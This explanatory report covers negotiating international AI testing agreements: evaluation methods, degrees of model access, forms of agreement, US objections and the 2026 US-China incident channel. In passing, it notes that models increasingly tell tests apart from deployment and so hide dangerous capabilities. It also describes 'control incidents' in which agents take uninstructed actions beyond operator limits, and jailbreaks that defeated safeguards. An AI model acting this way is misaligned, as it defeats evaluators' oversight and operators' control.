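# Negotiating multilateral agreements on AI testing when a major party resists external review

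## What an AI testing agreement asks of its parties

An AI testing agreement commits governments, AI developers or both to test advanced AI models together, or to share what they learn from testing them separately. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time that can write text, produce code and carry out many other tasks. Governments have discussed such agreements since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

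Some of the states and companies whose participation matters most object to external review, meaning evaluation, audit or inspection by a body they do not control. Some also object to signing a multilateral text. The United States, for instance, would not join a G7 testing group that France proposed in autumn 2026, according to *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (UA.News, 2026), which cites Politico Europe. Whether a refusal leaves room for negotiation depends partly on what the party would have had to hand over, which varies greatly between testing agreements.

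### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured trial of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, describes the usual methods. Benchmarks are fixed sets of scored tasks that allow comparison between models. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the model being tested. Audits can also check whether the company follows its own policies and outside standards.

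Governments do some of this work themselves, through AI security or safety institutes. The most active is probably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's assessments cover cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. An earlier AISI plan, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, also included studies of how much a model adds to what a malicious person could do without it.

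Evaluators first decide which claim or decision the test should inform, then choose or build the tasks. Next they carry out elicitation, which means searching for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's best performance, because a dangerous model can look harmless if it is prompted badly. They then run the tasks, read the transcripts for errors, and report the result with its uncertainty. Government institutes from ten jurisdictions broadly agree on these steps, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

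A clean test result does not prove that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in real use. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary deployment, so evaluators can miss a dangerous capability. techUK (2024), a British trade association, noted that AISI did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". An agreement can therefore give its parties evidence about a model but cannot certify that it is safe, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how much access evaluators have to the model and the company.

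### Levels of access

The shallowest level of access is the public interface. Evaluators send inputs and read outputs, as any customer does, and once a model is on sale they may need no special permission. AISI ran such tests on publicly available models in April 2024 and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, defeated the safeguards. The developer exposes almost nothing beyond what its customers already have, but evaluators learn less than they would like. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the model is able to do, that query limits can leave too few runs for reliable statistics, and that a danger found after release has already reached the public. Giving evaluators the same kind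 of access before release avoids the last problem, but it shows outsiders an unfinished product.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed shows evaluators whether it is unable to explain how to build a weapon or only refuses to. This matters because safeguards fail. Developers call this version a "helpful-only" model. It has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the developer can also switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. But evaluators with this access could misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it to help with a cyberattack. A leaked record of how the testers got past the filters would also help other attackers.

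Evaluators can be given different degrees of access to a model's internals. With grey-box access, they may see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, observe some of the activity inside it, or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can read and alter all of its internal states. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that question-and-answer testing had missed. But access also puts the developer's technology at risk. Word probabilities alone can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design. With fuller access, an evaluator might recover some of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies all the weights has the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and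 letting evaluators work through a controlled connection or on site.

A developer can grant access to its records and staff independently of access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for training data, source code, logs and organisational documents, and an auditor would normally want to question the people behind them. The records can show what the developer found in its own tests and chose not to publish, and whether it tested the model only with the safeguards on. Opening them also reveals the most about the developer. A description of the training data can give away methods that competitors would copy, and Bengio and colleagues observe that secrecy about data sometimes conceals the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. A developer that keeps its files closed can still give yes-or-no assurances about them, which Charnock and colleagues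 think can help evaluators interpret their own results. OpenAI, for example, assured METR, an American evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

Negotiators should be careful with terms for model access, because experts define them differently. Charnock and colleagues class access to a helpful-only model as black-box access, the shallowest kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as outside-the-box access, along with access to the company's records. Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, which the other two do not. A clause that grants "white-box access" could therefore give an evaluator the training data or withhold it, depending on whose definition the parties had in mind. It is safer for the agreement to list the items an evaluator will receive.

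Access also includes the time testers are given. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance with the EU AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models Anthropic released in 2025. With so little time, testers mostly reuse existing methods and find the obvious weaknesses.

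The security worries are real, although they also suit companies that would rather not be examined. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven risks of outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login credentials, and access that outlasts the test. Their study covers private evaluators but not government regulators, so it barely addresses states' greatest fear, that a foreign government will learn from the review.

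### Four things the parties can share

Parties to an agreement can share test methods, test results, incident reports, or access to the models. Negotiators often call all four "cooperation on testing", but a party that refuses to share one may be willing to share another.

*Test methods* are the easiest to share, since they need not mention any particular model. The institutes' network completed its first guidance document in 2026, covering the choice of benchmarks, comparability between evaluations, elicitation and log-keeping (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The United States has taken part in this work, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, undertook to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Some details of test methods are still sensitive. A model that has seen the test questions in training will score too well,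 and details of a successful jailbreak help attackers, so Canada's institute has argued for openness with selective exceptions. Governments sometimes disclose less than that. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

*Test results* give other parties some information about an actual model, but the party that ran the test decides how much to share. It can send the full report, a summary, or only a statement that it found nothing alarming. It can also stop sharing results. The US government's testing centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published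 by América TeVé. Recipients without access to the model cannot rerun the test, however good the report is.

*Incident reports* cover things that have already gone wrong. In October 2026 three US agencies published guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should meet any legal duties they have and also voluntarily tell two US government bodies about incidents and near-misses. The guidance also encourages early publication where appropriate. If an incident isn't published, a foreign institute would learn of it only if the company or Washington chose to pass the report on.

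*Access to the models* is full external review, because the outside evaluator chooses the questions and can follow up on an answer that looks wrong. In the other three cases, the party under scrutiny or its own government selects what to disclose. Resistance therefore tends to concentrate on access, and a proposal that bundles access with incident reports, as the French one did, can lose a party that might have accepted the reports alone.

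### Who can withhold access

Frontier models come from very few countries. Bengio and colleagues reproduce figures showing that 64.5% of the "notable" AI models produced in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier" because it includes models selected for historical significance or number of citations, and the figures are two years old in a field that changes quickly. Still, for most governments, the models they would like to test belong to companies in another country.

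Outside access to AI models "remains dependent on developer discretion", according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and often amounts to the public interface. Laws have begun to change this, but unevenly. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, but it gives outsiders no right to test models. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it. Where no such law applies, a company can refuse outside testing.

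A government can also block access to a model it does not own. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models, on 9 June 2026. Four days later it announced that it was closing access to them because the US government had demanded that foreigners not use them, B.T. reported in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The stated reason was national security. G7 leaders, who met from 15 to 17 June, discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" back in, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. President Macron told reporters that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, Japan Today reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Unless such an order exempts foreign evaluators, it applies to them as well as to foreign customers, so a company's consent to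 a test abroad may not be enough.

Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download the weights and then run, modify or inspect the model. Several leading Chinese developers release models this way. After release, neither the company nor its government can do much to prevent an evaluation, although both can still withhold the training records and unreleased versions. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies keep internal systems more capable than those they sell.

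A test by a national institute is external to the developer but internal to the institute's country, so other governments have to take the result on trust. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The new phrase is an official name for AI in general and does not imply superhuman abilities. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Even without that request, other governments would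 have to take the centre's results on trust, as China would with a British test.

### Kinds of text and what they bind

Parties can put the same commitment into texts of very different force.

| Kind of text | Who approves it | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Each state that consents to it, usually by ratification | Those states, under international law |
| Joint statement | Every named participant | Normally no one in law; participants answer for it politically |
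| Presidency summary | The chair of the meeting alone | No other participant |
| Memorandum of understanding | The governments or agencies that sign it | Usually no one in law, though the wording decides |
| Voluntary pledge | The company or state that makes it | Its maker's reputation, unless a law or contract adds more |

A treaty binds states but does not by itself bind companies, so a government would generally need domestic legislation or the developer's agreement to open a developer's models to foreign evaluators. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, gives no foreign body a right to test a model.

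Readers of press reports can easily confuse a joint statement with a presidency summary, because both appear after a meeting and can use much the same language. At their June 2026 summit, the G7 leaders said in a joint statement that they would have officials assess the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and labour markets. France's text of 20 October 2026 on closer coordination over AI risks was a presidency summary, which France could issue without American approval.

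Non-binding agreements can still lead to testing. The British and American institutes worked under a memorandum in 2024, and AISI reported that they had begun to implement joint testing. It also credited the testing agreement at Bletchley with "real engagement" from leading companies, though the institute was judging its own programme. Company pledges have a more mixed record. Sixteen developers promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and many have done so, but Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies fulfilled some measures more than others.

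### The main forums

The AI summits (Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and India in 2026) bring governments and developers together and tend to end in declarations and pledges. The G7 has no formal powers and consists of the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Italy, the United Kingdom and Germany, with the EU also taking part. The G20 is a larger group of major economies that includes China, India and Brazil. The United Nations gives every member state a seat in its General Assembly and has its own scientific panel on AI. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the institutes' network had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network links bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United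 Kingdom and the United States, but none from China.

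## Finding out why a party resists

Sixty-one countries signed the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Neither government explained exactly why at the time, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said only that the government signed up to initiatives in the national interest. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, was not surprised that the US administration rejected a text about "inclusive" and "equitable" AI. She could not tell whether the British objected to a particular passage or wanted to stay on good terms with President Trump.

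These explanations call for different responses. If the wording was the problem, the hosts could have redrafted a paragraph, but if the UK was following the US, redrafting would not have helped until the US changed its position. A negotiator who makes concessions before knowing the reason may weaken the text and still not get the signature.

### The objections on record

American officials have voiced at least six objections to international AI arrangements. Most of these officials were talking about something other than model testing, so it is worth checking what each one meant.

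Trump has been blunt about the fear of losing a technological lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. He was talking about China, and his argument is weaker when applied to an ally that is not competing for first place.

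A second objection is that outsiders will steal secrets. Vice President Vance said in Paris that some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that Chinese developers "distill" American models, which he called "a polite scientific word for steal". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It doesn't require a copy of the weights, so an official who fears it may distrust even an evaluator who only puts questions to the model. Both men were accusing rivals rather than allied testing institutes, but the American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models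 also covered allies.

The complaint about bureaucracy comes from Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI could not lead to a better future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". UA.News reports that an anonymous White House official raised a similar concern about the French G7 proposal. Kratsios announced several new American programmes in the same speech, including an initiative on standards for AI agents, so he apparently does not object to new programmes as such.

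Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and complained of "onerous international rules", according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His examples were the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its data protection law, the GDPR, which he said burdens small firms with legal costs. Neither law is about testing frontier models. Vance also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it, so he did not reject international rules altogether.

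At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In New Delhi he said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and added that governance "must be local". Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The differences in wording matter to a negotiator because the UN statement would not cover seven governments comparing test results without an international body or central control, while the New Delhi statement could cover almost anything.

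The sixth objection is about timing. UA.News reported that France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said Washington had asked its G7 partners to wait for the US assessment. Bessent had told the House committee in September that the administration had already spent six months developing a framework for AI innovation and safety. A party that asks others to wait ought to give an end date. The White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, so France could reasonably ask which assessment was still open and when it would finish.

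Officials may also have interests they do not present as objections. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, an American executive order on AI exports seeks worldwide adoption of US technologies, standards and governance models. A testing standard written elsewhere could conflict with that aim, even if it exposed no secrets and created no new office. CSIS also connects the American position to doubts about whether large-scale risks from AI are real. Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" he criticised at the UN. Negotiators who justified testing by the danger of cyberattacks would not need to persuade officials that existential risk is real.

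### Testing that Washington accepts

The same administration accepts considerable testing. CAISI tests models at home, and Bessent told the House committee that federal agencies had been examining AI models for more than five months. The United States also joined the G7's June statement on frontier models and endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the Indian summit. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, took this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

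In prepared remarks on 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The two countries had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yet less than two months earlier, Trump had said he was not looking to open American AI up to China.

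The two statements are compatible if "opening up" means handing over technology, not comparing test methods. But Trump and Bessent may want different things. Bessent was also describing an exchange he expected, not one that had taken place. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably fallen since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

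None of these arrangements gives a foreign government the right to examine an American model, so that is probably where Washington's resistance is strongest.

### What China has said and left unsaid

China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in September 2025 that China supports the UN "in playing a central role in global AI governance", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. He welcomed the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and mentioned China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. He also said that governance frameworks and standards should rest on broad consensus.

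Ma objected to "high fences around a small yard", a phrase usually aimed at American controls on technology exports. He also asked governments not to draw ideological lines or define national security too broadly. He did not mention the G7, but a testing group open only to a few Western allies and Japan would probably attract the same criticism. Russia complained at the same meeting that Western states were over-represented on the Council.

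Ma said nothing about foreign inspection of Chinese models. He called for "accountability mechanisms" and for AI to remain under human control, but neither phrase commits China to accepting outside evaluators or rules them out. His silence is not evidence of consent or refusal, because the debate was about peace and security in general and nobody had put a specific inspection proposal to him.

A negotiator would have to ask China why it resists. Foreign institutes can already test China's open-weight models, so the useful questions are about what Chinese companies still control: unreleased models, training records, and the staff who could explain them. The negotiator could start with Ma's complaint that other governments stretch the concept of national security to keep technology from China, and ask whether Beijing would accept the same limit on its own use of the concept when a foreign evaluator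 asks to see a Chinese model.

### Who has to agree at home

A negotiator may want an agreement but be unable to sign it. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam analysed this problem by describing international negotiation as two games that the same people play at once. At the first level, negotiators bargain with each other over a provisional agreement. At the second, each bargains at home with those who can approve or block it, such as legislators, ministries and industry. Putnam called this domestic approval "ratification", even without a formal vote.

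Putnam's central concept is the "win-set", the set of agreements that would win approval at home. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. Suppose the American negotiator could get approval for sharing test methods or incident reports, but not for access to models. Suppose the French negotiator could defend an agreement on incident reports or on access, but not one on test methods alone. The two can then agree only on incident reports, whatever they personally prefer.

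A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but a smaller one can get a party better terms. A negotiator who can plausibly claim that the legislature would reject further concessions has a good reason to refuse them. Negotiators therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their difficulties at home, and the other side should check such claims where it can.

Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. He argued that each government agreed partly because some of its own officials already wanted the policy, and foreign pressure helped them win the argument. Negotiators on AI testing should likewise look for people inside the resisting government who want more testing for their own reasons.

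The kind of agreement determines who in Washington has to approve it. A treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present, which almost always means support from both parties. A non-binding joint statement needs no vote in Congress, so the White House and the agencies can settle it among themselves. Congress still controls the money for any promised testing, and it can pass laws that require or forbid cooperation.

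Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January. Guo, discussing Trump's dealings with China, told CNA that he now has less room to deliver what he has promised. But the elections could have the opposite effect on testing if the new majorities want closer scrutiny of AI companies than the White House does. Foreign diplomats can ask the relevant committee members what they would support.

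The agencies are divided as well. Bessent has complained publicly that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was slow to limit sales of some Nvidia chips to China, CNA reported. Their dispute is about chips, and the two departments may not divide the same way over testing, since Bessent wants tighter chip controls but also expects to compare test methods with China. Still, the division creates a practical problem, because the Treasury leads on AI with China while CAISI, which has the testing expertise, belongs to Commerce. Guo thought the Chinese no longer knew whom they could talk to. A promise from one department may be worth little until the other agrees to do the work.

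Companies have no formal vote, but they hold the models, and CAISI tests those models only with their consent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told G7 leaders in June 2026 that governments should make the rules. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he said, according to Japan Today. He was supporting government authority in general, so a negotiator would still need to ask whether OpenAI would let a French institute test an unreleased model. Company support can also backfire. Bessent warned the House committee against letting the large labs capture regulation, so he might distrust a testing scheme because they endorsed it.

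### Changing one feature at a time

A party may object to an offer because of its substance, form or timing, or because it wants something in return. A party that objects to the substance does not want to do the thing at all, such as letting a foreign evaluator question its models. One that objects to the form would do it under a different text, forum or organisation, and one that objects to the timing would do it later. Negotiators cannot always tell from the stated reason which objection applies, because "unnecessary bureaucracy" can be a sincere complaint or a polite way to decline.

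A negotiator can test a party's stated objection by varying the offer. The negotiator first lists the offer's features: what the parties would share, who would take part, what kind of text they would approve, who would run the work, when it would start, and what each side would gain. The negotiator then predicts which change would satisfy the party if its stated objection were the real one, proposes that change while keeping everything else the same, and sees whether the party's answer changes.

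| Stated objection | One change to try | What a yes would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a lead | Share test methods instead of model access | The party fears giving away technology |
| Exposure of secrets | Hold the same tests on the developer's premises | The party worries about security, not about scrutiny |
| New bureaucracy | Give the work to existing institutes | The party objects to a new organisation |
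| Slower industry | Set a fixed limit on how long tests can delay a release | The party objects to delay, not to tests |
| Global governance | Put the same commitments in a bilateral memorandum | The party objects to the forum |
| Own assessment first | Set a start date after the assessment ends | The party needs time |

France plans to return to the G7 talks in December, where it could check whether the complaint about bureaucracy is the real objection. It could offer the same testing and information exchange as before, in the same joint statement, but drop the proposed high-level group and ask each country's existing institute to name a contact person. If Washington agrees, the new group was probably the obstacle. France should then ask which American agency will provide the contact and send a draft sentence, because agreeing in principle is easy.

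If Washington still refuses, France puts the group back into the proposal and instead changes the start date so that work begins only after the American assessment. Acceptance would suggest that Washington objected to the timing. After another refusal, France would restore the original date and remove model testing, leaving only the exchange of information on risks and incidents. If Washington accepts that version, it objects to testing itself, and redesigning the institution is unlikely to help. Finally, France could return to the full proposal and add something Washington wants, perhaps G7 support for the American work on agent standards. Acceptance would then suggest that Washington had refused earlier because it was offered too little in return.

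Officials usually do better to raise these variations informally, as questions, before ministers make a formal offer. Asking "Would you join if the existing institutes did the work?" commits neither side, and the French can still withdraw the idea.

The method can mislead when a party has two objections and either one is enough to make it refuse. If Washington dislikes both the new group and the early start, it will reject an offer that fixes only one of them. France might then conclude that the Americans oppose testing, even though they would have accepted a later start without a new group. After several refusals, changing two features together is worth trying before giving up.

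A party can also answer strategically. Once the Americans realise that each refusal produces a better offer, they have a reason to keep refusing. France can limit this by making each concession conditional on a specific American commitment.

Some features are hard to change separately. Moving from the G7 to a bilateral memorandum also removes five other governments and probably shortens the text. Removing the high-level group might also remove the only people who would notice if a country stopped sharing information. The Americans might then say yes because the agreement had become weaker, not less bureaucratic.

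Circumstances can also change between one offer and the next. The United States refused the Paris statement in 2025 and endorsed the Delhi Declaration a year later. Both were declarations of a kind that is normally not legally binding, so voluntariness alone does not explain the different outcomes. The host, the wording and the theme of the summit had all changed, and the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. The Stimson Center, another American think tank, noted that the American position at the Security Council in September 2025 also differed in tone from earlier ones. Because an old refusal may no longer reflect what the government thinks, it is sensible to repeat the original offer before making concessions to change it.

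## Choosing between bilateral talks, a small group and a universal forum

In 2026 the United States negotiated with China over AI incidents, discussed access to American models with the rest of the G7, signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners, and voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. The same administration took all four positions, so what Washington will accept probably depends on the forum as well as the content. Negotiators who have some idea why a party resists can look for a forum that avoids the objection, but every forum has drawbacks.

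| | Bilateral talks | Small group | Universal forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two governments can agree quickly, though they may be slow to act | Fairly quick if the members already work together | Slow, often a year or more for each step |
| Secrecy | Highest | Moderate, since every member can leak | Low |
| Depth of commitment | High between some allies, low between rivals | Depends on the least willing member | Usually low |
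| Legitimacy | Weak outside the two countries | Limited, and excluded states may object | Highest |
| Power to block | Either side can end the talks | One member can usually stop a joint statement | One state cannot stop a majority vote in the General Assembly |

Depth means how far a commitment makes parties do things they would not otherwise do. A promise to give foreign evaluators two weeks with an unreleased model is deeper than a promise to exchange views. Legitimacy here means how readily governments outside the arrangement accept it as fair.

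The table's last row can be misleading, because a party that cannot block a text can still refuse to participate. If a majority of UN members pass a resolution over American objections, they still cannot make an American company hand over a model.

### Washington and Beijing, May to November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman. The US government seems to have given the subject less prominence. Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal* lists aircraft sales, farm goods, rare earths, Iran and North Korea among the results the White House announced, but nothing on AI. In July, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the talks would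 take place in September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026).

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The negotiators reportedly kept American chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

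China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held the first session of their AI dialogue that same week. They placed it under their existing trade consultations, which Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The talks could therefore start without a new organisation, and this probably appealed to an administration that complains about bureaucracy. But the arrangement put trade officials in charge of a technical subject and made the dialogue vulnerable to disputes over tariffs and chips.

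Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own account. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The sides agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
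| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The first three rows match so closely that the negotiators had probably agreed on the wording together. The two sides differ only on the name for the technology. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", but China has continued to write "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim, and that the foreign ministry spoke of respecting American wording.

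Because each side issued its own readout, this disagreement over terms did no harm. A joint statement would have required one side to give up its term or both to accept a clumsy double label. Other negotiators who disagree over vocabulary can also write separate versions, provided they check that both impose the same duties.

The duties here were vague. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

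Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side and assign technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes. Triolo thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country would be an obvious trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

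The United States has only partly met Triolo's first condition, because the October guidance on control incidents relies on voluntary reports. If a company doesn't report an incident, the government may have nothing to pass on.

By mid-November the channel was still not working, according to several people familiar with the discussions cited in Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. They did not say why, but said the governments had until then relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that Bessent was due to meet He again in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the emergency channel. Days before the meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls, including on Chinese firms that rent computing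 power abroad.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese readout does not mention the incident channel or model testing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and noted that the United States had not yet published its own account.

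The next day, Bessent emphasized a different point, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he described a narrower rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks, so readers cannot check which one the presidents meant. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

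Six months of talks have produced a dialogue, an agreed incident channel and an oral understanding about military AI. Neither Xinhua in its readout nor Bessent in his interview, as reported, announced that the channel had opened. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent predicted on 10 November also remains an expectation. The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 in Florida in December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January. China has kept relations tolerable by extending its pause on export curbs for some critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

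Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow, VOA reported. He may be right about access to models, which neither government has publicly offered. But the two governments are at least discussing how to test models before release, and they have done so in bilateral talks, which expose them least to other governments.

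### What two allies managed

The United States and the United Kingdom went much further with a similarly informal arrangement. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding under which their AI safety institutes would align their methods, share information and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. They also planned to explore staff exchanges. In November 2024 the institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release, and in December they published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

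The United States chose bilateral talks and non-binding commitments with both Britain and China, so the forum does not explain the difference between the two cases. The British and Americans had specialist institutes ready to do the testing, and the companies agreed to give them access. The United States also had little reason to fear that British evaluators would help a rival catch up. In the talks with China, trade officials were involved first, and the technical staff have not yet been named publicly.

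Bilateral agreements also become cumbersome as more countries take part. The institutes' network has ten members, so if every pair wanted its own memorandum, they would have to negotiate 45. Each could define "access" or "confidential" differently. A country outside a bilateral agreement also learns only what the two parties choose to tell it. These are good reasons to try a small group once several governments want the same thing.

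### A group that Washington chose

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is about protecting AI supply chains. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. The nine partners are the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA (2026). The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI depends on.

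The declaration shows that the administration will sign a multilateral text about AI when it approves of the subject and the other signatories. The declaration's aims fit American policy closely, and the provisions that VOA describes do not give foreign evaluators access to any signatory's models. The signature is therefore not evidence that Washington would accept a testing agreement in the same group.

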